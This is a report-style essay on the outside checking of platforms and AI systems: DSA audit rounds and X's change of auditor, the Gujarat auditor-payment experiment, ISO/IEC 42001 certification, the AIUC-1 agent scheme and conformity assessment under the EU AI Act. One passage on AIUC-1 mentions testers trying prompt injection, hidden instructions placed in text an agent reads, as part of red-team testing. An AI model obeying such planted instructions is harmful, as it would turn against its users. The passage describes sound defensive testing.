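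TikTok received worse conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting figures. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the conclusions may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' compliance. They worked only from the public versions of four reports. The confidential annexes may contain better tests, but the public cannot benefit from tests it cannot see.

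### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural tests, in which automated accounts use the platform as people would and record what it shows them. To check for profiling of minors, they would create one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries. Each account would first watch videos on its assigned topic, such as gaming or fitness, and then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would count the advertisements that matched each account's topic. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

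This would provide evidence of what the platform does over time, and the auditor could repeat the test on other platforms. But the proposed decision rule has a flaw. Suppose 10% of advertisements would match an account's topic by chance, but 40% match for adults and 30% for minors. With enough accounts, the difference between adults and minors would be statistically significant and the platform would pass, although it was plainly using minors' interests to choose advertisements. With very few accounts, a compliant platform could fail because the difference was too small to detect. It would be better to test whether minors who watch gaming videos get more gaming advertisements than minors who watch fitness videos.

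The researchers also acknowledge that the automated accounts have to be built and maintained for each platform, that they do not behave much like real people, and that earlier studies of this kind have been hard to replicate. Behavioural tests do not assess complaint handling, security or governance, so the researchers want them used alongside conventional audits. Outsiders can run the behavioural tests without the platform's consent, which conventional auditors need.

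### Results of the first two rounds

Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Most of their recommendations were for clearer policies or better documentation. In at least three reports, for example, the auditors advised the platform to clarify when a new feature requires an extra risk assessment, but did not name any feature that should have had one.

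KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) provides the fullest comparison of the two rounds. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Overall opinions barely changed, with 84% negative in the first round and 83% in the second, as expected when a single failure can make the overall opinion negative. KPMG is not neutral, because it audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round and was therefore partly assessing its own work. Its analysis also ends with contact details for its DSA compliance experts.

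The improvement could mean that platforms got better or that the audits changed, but some of it probably reflects real progress. Many first-year failures concerned missing procedures, which a company can write within a year. KPMG found that platforms had added contact points and support for more languages, often midway through the audit period. Recommender systems received no negative conclusions, compared with between 13% and 25% of conclusions the year before, depending on the obligation. KPMG reports that most platforms now offer a recommender option without profiling, though many still disclose too little about how their systems weigh different factors.

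But the figures can be misleading. KPMG counted 23 services in the second round and 19 in the first, and one of the newcomers, the pornography site Stripchat, received only positive conclusions. The percentages also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose the first round had 100 conclusions, of which 72 were positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If auditors then reached no conclusion on five of the 11 failures and nothing else changed, the negative share would fall to 6% and the positive share would rise to 76%. Something similar happened at X, where two obligations on risk management went from a negative conclusion to no conclusion.

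Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second, with the same auditor both times. However, its auditor gave conclusions for whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every obligation in the article, so one failure could count several times.

The conclusions also moved in both directions. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and the share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. Platforms must also prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations officially recognised for spotting illegal content, and the share of negative conclusions on that duty rose from zero to 23%. Auditors had little to test in the first round because national regulators had barely begun to appoint trusted flaggers.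 The figures are consistent with a mixture of real improvements by platforms, changes in what auditors could examine, and changes in what they chose to judge. Separating these would require applying the same tests to the same platforms in both years.

### The third round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on 1 December 2026, when some reports had not yet been published. KPMG published its count of the previous round in January, so comparable figures for the third round are unlikely before 2027.

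The main change so far is in the criteria for protecting children. Most companies now compare their measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Auditors can do the same, which gives them a firmer standard than the platform's own definitions. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The refusal shows that a negative audit conclusion, even when repeated, can have little effect by itself.

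### Why auditors decline to judge obligations under investigation

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating Meta. AliExpress, Instagram and TikTok also received such "disclaimers of opinion". For all four services, the disclaimers covered the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to areas such as elections, public health and fundamental rights. Albert traces the practice to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors that they should often refrain from judging an obligation that the Commission is investigating.

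The auditors' stated reason is that they lack evidence, since the Commission may have documents they have not seen that might change their conclusion. BDO adds that it could not design adequate tests because it did not know the criteria behind the Commission's case against X. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal liability if they approve something that the Commission later finds unlawful. That fear seems reasonable, given how vague the obligations are.

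The argument about evidence is weaker. A regulator might always know something that an auditor does not, whether or not it has opened an investigation. Auditors normally deal with this by basing their conclusions on the evidence they have and stating its limits. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows them to skip an obligation for this reason, and points out that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. He adds that an investigation is a reason for doubt and so should lead to more testing. The public is currently least likely to see an auditor's conclusion on the obligations that most worry the Commission, and Albert warns that appeals could prolong this for years.

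### X and its two auditors

X's auditor did not follow this practice. The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023. FTI Consulting audited the platform between March and August 2024, using standards from an association of IT auditors rather than ISAE 3000. It still reached conclusions on the obligations under investigation, and wrote that these conclusions did not prejudge the Commission's findings.

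FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) criticises X for not assessing the risks of each of its recommender systems. It also criticises X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, purely as a safeguard, without asking whether the policy might also create risks. X judged its safeguards by how much prohibited content users reported, so it could not show that they reduced any particular risk, and it relied on users to state their own age. FTI also said that X had withheld some information as commercially sensitive or legally privileged. According to Albert, X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment.

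X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) accepted many of FTI's smaller recommendations and refused most of the important ones. X said it would wait to act on those about risk assessment, risk reduction and its public database of advertisements because the Commission was investigating, the law was unclear, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's decision. The Commission has the final say, but FTI had asked X to define the purpose of each safeguard and measure whether it worked, which would be useful under almost any reading of the law.

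X had a better case on age checks. It argued that few of its users were minors, that the Commission was still preparing guidelines, and that the technical standard FTI suggested would involve collecting extra personal data, which the DSA does not require. But the Commission later stated in its guidelines that a user's own statement of age was not sufficient, as FTI had found.

For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress switched auditors.

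BDO gave no conclusion on ten obligations that were under investigation, and none of its conclusions on the other 65 was negative. It called its overall opinion "negative" because of the ten missing conclusions, and said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". This seems inconsistent with the delegated regulation, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion. KPMG notes that the same kind of gap led to no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram.

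| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | X's reply | BDO, 2025 | Commission, by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the factors behind systemic risks | Negative | Refused | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Reduce systemic risks | Negative | Refused | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Protect minors | Negative | Refused, pending guidelines | Not negative | No decision |
| Keep a searchable database of advertisements | Positive with comments | Refused | No conclusion | Breach |
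| Report on moderators and accuracy by language | Negative | Agreed to most of it | Not negative | No decision |

For 14 of the 65 obligations, BDO examined only the design of X's procedures, because X had reported no occasion to use them. These obligations include suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and people who frequently file unfounded complaints. A platform of X's size very likely had such users in ten months, and FTI had referred to suspensions for illegal content the year before. BDO may have had a good explanation, but its summary does not give one.

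The implementation report that X adopted in September 2025 contains no planned changes (X, 2025). In each of its ten entries, which cover these 14 obligations, X states that the auditor made no recommendations. On paper, X went from many faults to none, although it had refused to fix the most serious ones.

The advertising database is a rare case where an auditor's judgement can be compared with the regulator's. FTI found the database too hard for an average user to search, but rated it "positive with comments". The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found the same database in breach of the DSA, after preliminary findings that it was neither properly searchable nor reliable. X's defence included a claim about the audit's conclusions, but this did not change the result. Even the strictest of the first-round auditors was therefore more lenient than the regulator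 on this point. The Commission fined X €120 million in total for this breach and two others, concerning its blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data.

eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* records that the Commission opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over its AI tool Grok. The investigation concerns risk assessment, risk reduction and the related reporting duties. Scott and Jahangir describe the issue as the creation of sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In 2024 FTI had advised X to cover every current element of the platform in its risk assessments, and to find ways of detecting and labelling generated images. X declined both recommendations. Labels would not have stopped Grok from producing such images, but a proper assessment might have identified the danger earlier.

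### What platforms changed

X's first implementation report lists some concrete changes. X fixed a faulty link that had made it hard for EU users and authorities to find the right contact form. It rewrote its public explanation of how it recommends posts and promised to add a short version to its terms of service. It also promised to explain users' rights of appeal in the summary of those terms and to publish its moderation accuracy for each EU language. BDO reached no negative conclusions on these points, which suggests that X did at least some of this.

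Before FTI finished its audit, X made the change most relevant to users by adding an option not based on profiling to the recommender system that ranks replies in conversations. Its other recommender systems already had one. FTI noted that X had added the option "very recently", too late for the auditors to test it properly. Nobody outside X can be sure that the audit caused the change, but the timing is consistent with a company fixing a problem because it expects a bad finding.

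Most of the other changes concern web pages, reports and paperwork, partly because auditors mainly asked for such things and partly because X refused the recommendations that would have affected what people see. KPMG's analysis of all the platforms found little evidence that repairs to content moderation would last. It does record one substantial change in behaviour, which is that several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether to be sure of complying with the ban on profiling them. They were responding to the ban, though the prospect of an audit may have encouraged them.

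Pressure from the Commission has produced larger changes. TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive data. X's advertisement database allows the clearest comparison between audits and Commission pressure, because both an auditor and the Commission criticised it. In 2024 the auditor, FTI, recommended better searches, and X refused. After the Commission fined X, according to the European Commission, the company committed to better search features, faster responses and automated access to the data. It also agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data. An external auditor will check the changes against these commitments, and the Commission has the power to fine X again.

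### Would independent payment improve the audits?

X's change of auditor raises the old worry that a company will not keep paying an auditor who criticises it. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

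Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

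Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Few studies of auditing have been able to show that better audits change how companies behave.

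The experiment supports the worry about client-paid auditors, but it tested all four features together, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The two settings also differ in important ways. A second technician can repeat a particulate reading and check it against a legal limit, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform has "diligently" assessed its effect on elections, because that is a matter of judgement. In Gujarat, the regulator could also impose severe penalties on heavy polluters, which gave those factories a reason to clean up once the auditors reported truthfully.

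DSA auditors do not seem to behave like the old Gujarat auditors, who nearly always passed their clients. Over 80% of the overall opinions have been negative, yet most platforms kept their auditors, including Pornhub, which kept FTI after a negative finding on a central obligation. If payment distorts these audits, it probably does so more through the choice of lenient criteria and easy tests than through false results. A randomly assigned auditor with the same vague criteria might well write much the same report. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove their fear of liability, so the disclaimers might continue.

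Independent assignment would still have made a difference at X. After FTI found X in breach of certain obligations, X could not have chosen a firm whose industry group advised against judging them. Solarova and colleagues mention several ways to weaken the link between platform and auditor, including compulsory rotation and publicly funded audit bodies. The Gujarat results suggest combining such a reform with repeat checks, in which the Commission or another body redoes a random sample of each auditor's tests. This would require tests that others can repeat, such as well-designed tests with simulated users, rather than a statement that the auditor "inspected" a setting and found it satisfactory.

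## Certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 judges a company largely against its own plans, rather than against the law as a DSA auditor does. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and review cycles an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Certification is voluntary and open to any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI systems. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) guide *ISO/IEC 42001* stresses that the certificate does not cover products or services. A company can therefore hold one even if no outsider has ever tested its models.

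### What the standard requires

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), allows this scope to be one part of a larger company, in which case "top management" means whoever runs that part. Those managers write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set criteria for which risks are acceptable. The standard leaves these criteria to the organisation.

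Suppose the lender from the first section wants a certificate for its loan scoring. Its model has a five-point gap in wrongful refusals between recent immigrants and other applicants. To qualify, the lender would need the following.

- Risk assessment: the lender lists what could go wrong, such as the model failing in a recession, and compares each risk with its criteria.
- Impact assessment: it works out how the model could affect individuals, groups and society. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from a British certifier, includes foreseeable misuse and effects on rights such as non-discrimination.
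- Statement of applicability: it lists the controls it needs, with reasons for including or leaving out each one. A control is any measure that manages a risk, such as a rule that someone must test each new version of the model before release.
- Internal audit: someone acting for the lender checks whether staff follow these plans.
- Management review: senior managers consider the results and decide what to improve.

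An annex to the standard suggests 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in a blog post for the group Women in CyberSecurity. The lender can omit some if it justifies doing so, and can add its own. ISO acknowledges in a note that controls do not always have their intended effect.

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026. The European quality-management standard meant to support the EU's AI Act is a separate document.

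### How a company can pass with a biased model

Suppose the lender accepts a gap of up to six percentage points between groups. Its staff measure the gap every quarter, find that it is five points, record the figure and report it to management. An auditor might well find nothing wrong. A rival lender whose model has no gap would receive a finding if its staff had skipped two of their quarterly tests.

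The auditor could question a six-point tolerance with no reasoning behind it, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to replace it. Other standards may not help much either. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) describes a survey that named bias in AI systems as an area where standards are lacking, insufficient or fragmented.

An audit can still cover a model's behaviour if the company has set targets for it, because certifiers have to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. If the lender had aimed for a gap of three points, the auditor would have to ask why the gap was still five. This gives a cautious company a reason to choose targets it can easily meet, such as training 95% of its staff on the AI policy.

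### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the international rules for certifiers, which divide the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the company's documents to understand the design of its management system and see whether it is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, they check whether staff put the system into practice and follow the company's policies. The *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Readiness Guide* from Sensiba, an American audit firm, allows four months for preparation, one for stage 1 and up to three for stage 2.

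Auditors must use interviews, observation and a review of records. None of these involves sending an input to the model, although auditors may use other methods as well. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit adequately without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company provides access. The certifier could decide it does not need the material, so the certificate alone is not evidence that anyone outside the company has examined the code.

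Auditors look at a sample of the evidence, and they have to state this in their report. Suppose the lender updates its model hundreds of times a year and skips the impact assessment for 5% of the updates. An auditor who checks 20 updates at random will miss the problem about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

If the auditor finds a missing assessment, it counts as a "nonconformity", or failure to meet a requirement. The lender has to find the cause and propose a corrective action. It might discover that engineers had been labelling large updates as minor ones to avoid the paperwork, and change the release software so that nobody can launch an update without an assessment. The auditor is not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, because that would be consulting for the client.

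Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. If this takes more than six months, the auditors have to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a company can be certified with known faults that it has not yet fixed.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers less than the initial audit. They audit the whole system again before the certificate expires, and can also visit at short notice after a complaint. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, and must withdraw it or narrow its scope if the company does not resolve the problem in time.

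A lender could replace its model several times between annual visits. The company must promptly tell its certifier about changes that might affect the management system. The rules give examples such as changes to ownership, key staff, sites and scope, but not a new or retrained model.

### Who checks the certifiers

An accreditation body assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial. Most countries have one. The United Kingdom has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the United States has the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). BSI (2026), a British certification firm, announced in March that it had become the first certifier with accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover certification arrangements (Standards Australia, *Spotlight on*), so anyone relying on a certificate should check that the certifier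 is accredited.

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifiers. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists it among the requirements for accreditation. NABCB's checklist includes these rules:

- An auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training.
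- An auditor must already have spent ten days auditing management systems, or taken part in three such audits.
- The team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and machine-learning methods, and must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.
- The certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, recommend specific solutions to it or carry out its internal audits.
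- The certifier may not outsource the audits.
- The certifier needs insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The rules on consulting address an obvious conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as platforms do under the DSA. The experience requirements are fairly modest. A team leader would normally need to have worked on audits under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period that can last until the end of 2027, information-security audits can count instead. This is understandable because few auditors have experience with a new standard, but some teams will have a leader who knows much more about information security than about machine learning.

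Audit length depends largely on headcount. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many interviews an auditor needs, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a system could do, because a team of ten can run a model that affects millions of people.

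### What the public can see

A certificate lists the company, its location, the certifier, the standard, the dates, the scope and the version number of the statement of applicability. It must also include a statement that the company may not use it to label products. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid and what its scope is, although in exceptional cases the company can have this information restricted. Almost everything else is confidential by default, including the audit report, the nonconformities and the corrective actions. If somebody complains about a certified company, the certifier decides together with the company and the complainant whether to publish the outcome.

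The scope is the most informative part of a certificate. ISOQAR's guidance includes a sample scope for a company that uses an AI platform to check and report sales and marketing data. It covers only use by certain managers in the sales and marketing teams, "in accordance with Statement of Applicability Revision 3". If the company also used AI to screen job applicants, the certificate would not cover that. The company is not allowed to imply that the certificate covers activities outside the scope, but a reader who sees only "ISO 42001 certified" could easily assume that it does. The scope also refers to the company's list of controls, the Statement of Applicability, without including its contents.

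The customer-service software company Genesys, for example, says on its web page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that its certification shows it applies the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". If the certificate is valid and the certifier accredited, a reader can infer that outside auditors found the required policies and assessments in place, found evidence that staff followed them, and saw any major nonconformities corrected. The reader can ask the certifier which activities the certificate covers.

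The certificate does not show how often Genesys' software gives customers wrong answers, or whether it handles some accents better than others. It also does not show how much risk Genesys has decided to accept, which minor faults the company has yet to fix, or whether it changed any model to qualify. The auditors therefore did not establish enough to justify the word "ensure".

### Two alternatives

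The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not certify organisations against it. The framework overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST has published a table that matches the two. For example, both expect an organisation to decide how much risk management it needs based on the risks it is willing to take. A company that follows the framework may manage AI as well as one certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but outsiders must rely on the company's own account unless it commissions a separate assessment.

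AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a private firm that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. *axigetik*, from the consultancy Cabahu, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Certified companies undergo an annual audit and technical tests at least every quarter.

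| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | ISO and IEC | US government | AIUC, a private company |
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Technical tests by outsiders | At the auditor's discretion | None | Before certification, then at least quarterly |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | Nobody, as there is no certificate | AIUC |

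The main advantage of AIUC-1 is its technical tests. The testers look for false statements, leaks of private data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of other software. They also try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. These tests provide evidence about the agent's behaviour, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit need not provide. The testing is quarterly, which suits software that changes often.

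The weakness of AIUC-1 is that one company has so many roles. AIUC publishes the standard and approves the auditors. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC also helps each applicant fix its shortcomings, including technical ones, and then tests the agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not give a client that kind of help. A separate firm does the final audit, and one such firm, Schellman, describes itself as "an independent assessor only", but the technical tests are still not independent of AIUC.

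Companies that seek the certificate have also helped shape the standard. According to Plushcap's *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification*, the software company Intercom was a founding technical contributor to the group behind AIUC-1, and its agent Fin was among the first to receive a certificate. Intercom's experience may well have improved the standard, but a contributor is unlikely to favour requirements that its own product would fail. Established certifiers have begun to offer the scheme too, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows.

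### Whether certification changes an AI system

A Cloud Security Alliance account of how the company StackAware applied ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates the changes the standard can involve. StackAware uses ChatGPT, and one of its concerns was that confidential information might end up in OpenAI's training data and reappear in another customer's conversation. It required staff to opt out of training wherever possible and used a version of ChatGPT that turns training off. To deal with uncertainty about copyright, it relied on OpenAI's promise to cover some legal costs.

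The measures on training data could prevent harm. The copyright measure shifts part of the cost of a lawsuit to OpenAI but does not make ChatGPT less likely to copy protected work. Both count as risk treatments, though neither changes how the model behaves. StackAware had little power to change another company's model. A certified developer could do more, for example by retraining its own model after an impact assessment revealed a problem.

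The effect of certification would be hard to measure by comparing certified companies with others, because better-run companies are probably more likely to apply. Suppose 100 well-run companies each have one serious AI incident a year, and 100 badly run ones each have three. Sixty of the well-run companies and ten of the badly run ones get certified, and certification has no effect on incidents. The certified companies would average 1.3 incidents a year and the others 2.4, so certification would appear to cut incidents by 46%.

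The same problem arises with older certificates such as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management, because companies usually choose whether to seek those too. Researchers can reduce it by tracking companies from before they start preparing for certification and comparing them with similar companies that do not apply. They could still wrongly credit the certificate if a capable new manager both improved a company's models and applied for certification. In a stronger design, similar to the Gujarat experiment, a regulator would offer to pay for certification at randomly chosen companies.

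### Whether good records lead to better scrutiny

Supporters argue that certification is useful even if it does not change a model directly. *AI assessments*, which EY wrote with two accountancy bodies, argues that rigorous assessments can strengthen corporate governance and give people well-founded confidence in AI, though EY has an interest in this conclusion because it sells assessments. There is still a good argument for orderly records. Standards Australia's list of typical documents includes risk and impact assessments, monitoring records and event logs. If an applicant complained about the lender two years later, a regulator could ask for the quarterly measurements and see who accepted the six-point gap. Without such a system, a company might not have measured the gap at all.

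Critics can reply that the records are confidential, so they help only people with the power to demand them. The company also decides what to measure, and its lawyers may advise against writing down anything awkward. The public certificate may give the company undeserved credibility, a problem Jin and colleagues associate with vague standards. EY itself advises policymakers to address "expectation gaps" about AI assessments.

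If a regulator or court obtained the lender's file, the file could help rejected applicants more than the certificate, because it would show that managers knew about the gap and chose to accept it.

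## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and regulates some AI systems in much the same way as older EU laws regulate lifts and medical devices. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" system, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, this assessment is compulsory and concerns a particular AI system. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, however, the company that built the system does the assessment itself. The duties do not start until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether these assessments change AI systems.

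### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act has two routes for conformity assessment. Under internal control, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) checks its own work. Under the other route, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task) checks the provider's work.

Most high-risk systems do not need an external audit. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets the conformity assessment route by type of system. Verma and colleagues incorrectly write that notified bodies are responsible for evaluating hiring and education systems before deployment.

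| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | The provider | December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | August 2028 |

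The lender from the first section would therefore assess its own loan model. So would a company selling software that marks exams.

Biometric systems include software that identifies faces in a crowd or infers people's emotions. If such a system needs outside assessment and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead of a notified body.

High-risk AI in medical devices and similar products is more likely to need assessment by a notified body. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that a manufacturer need not hire one merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply official standards, and manufacturers can still do so if they also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

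### What a notified body does

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system. It gets full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This is less white-box access than Casper and colleagues recommend.

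The provider chooses the notified body, but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. After issuing a certificate, the notified body conducts periodic audits and may retest the system.

If the system fails the assessment, the notified body refuses the certificate, and the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Under the schemes in the previous sections, a bad result leads less directly to a change in the system. For example, an employer in New York can keep using a tool with poor impact ratios, and X refused its auditor's most important recommendations.

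### How a CV-screening tool would reach the market

Imagine a company that sells software for scoring job applications from 0 to 100. It would go through roughly these steps.

1. Classification. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A listed system can escape this label if it performs only a minor task, but not if it profiles people, as this tool does. In New York, an employer can avoid an audit by giving the score less weight, but that would not change the tool's status here.
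2. Testing. The company finds that the tool rejects 12% of qualified women and 9% of qualified men. It can use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for other gaps, if no other data would do and it follows strict safeguards. The Act sets no maximum gap. The company rebalances its training data, narrows the gap to one point and judges the remaining risk acceptable.
3. Documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the company to describe what the tool optimises for, where its training data came from, how accurate it is for particular groups, and how the company will monitor it after sale. The file must also contain signed and dated test reports.
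4. Internal control. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows the tool does too, and that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.
5. Declaration. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance. It then adds the CE mark found on other regulated products, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it.

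Annex VI does not require the assessor to be independent, so the assessor in step 4 could be the engineer who built the tool. Most auditors would therefore not call internal control an audit.

The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. If the tool keeps learning after its release, changes that the company planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. A company with a well-written plan could therefore update its tool for years without repeating the assessment.

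### What the public and the authorities can see

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what goes into the database. Anyone will be able to see who sells the CV tool, what it is for, which countries it is sold in, and a short description of its data and logic. The entry also includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

The instructions may well be the most useful part, because Article 13 of the Act requires them to state the tool's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. An outsider might therefore learn about the one-point gap between men and women, though the company could argue that including it was not appropriate.

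The database does not include the technical documentation, the test reports or the company's account of how it managed risks. Regulators can demand these records, and a public body that enforces discrimination law can obtain them through the regulator if it needs them for its work. A rejected applicant cannot obtain them herself and would have to persuade one of these authorities to examine them.

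According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, public authorities must also register their use of most listed systems and summarise how each system could affect people's rights. Private employers have no such duty, so a journalist could learn from the database that the CV tool exists, but not which companies use it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

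A provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk must still register it and state which exemption it relies on. This is better than the situation in New York, where an employer that considers itself exempt leaves no public record. The original Act also required a short summary of the provider's reasons, but the European Parliament and Council removed that requirement. The provider now has to show its reasoning only if a regulator asks.

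### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. The standards take legal effect when the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does not use them has to justify its own methods.

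The quality-management standard is the furthest along. Its draft, prEN 18286, appeared on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the final version in July 2026 as the first standard published in support of the Act. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to accompany it.

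A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. Lumenova AI (2025), in a guide updated after EN 18286 came out, notes that the Commission had not yet cited that standard. Once it does, the presumption would cover the quality management system and part of the duty to keep technical documentation. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 deals mainly with how a company works, so complying with it would not show that a CV-screening tool treats men and women equally. Biometric providers would still need a notified body, because they can avoid one only by applying standards that cover all the requirements for the system itself.

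### The delay and its side effects

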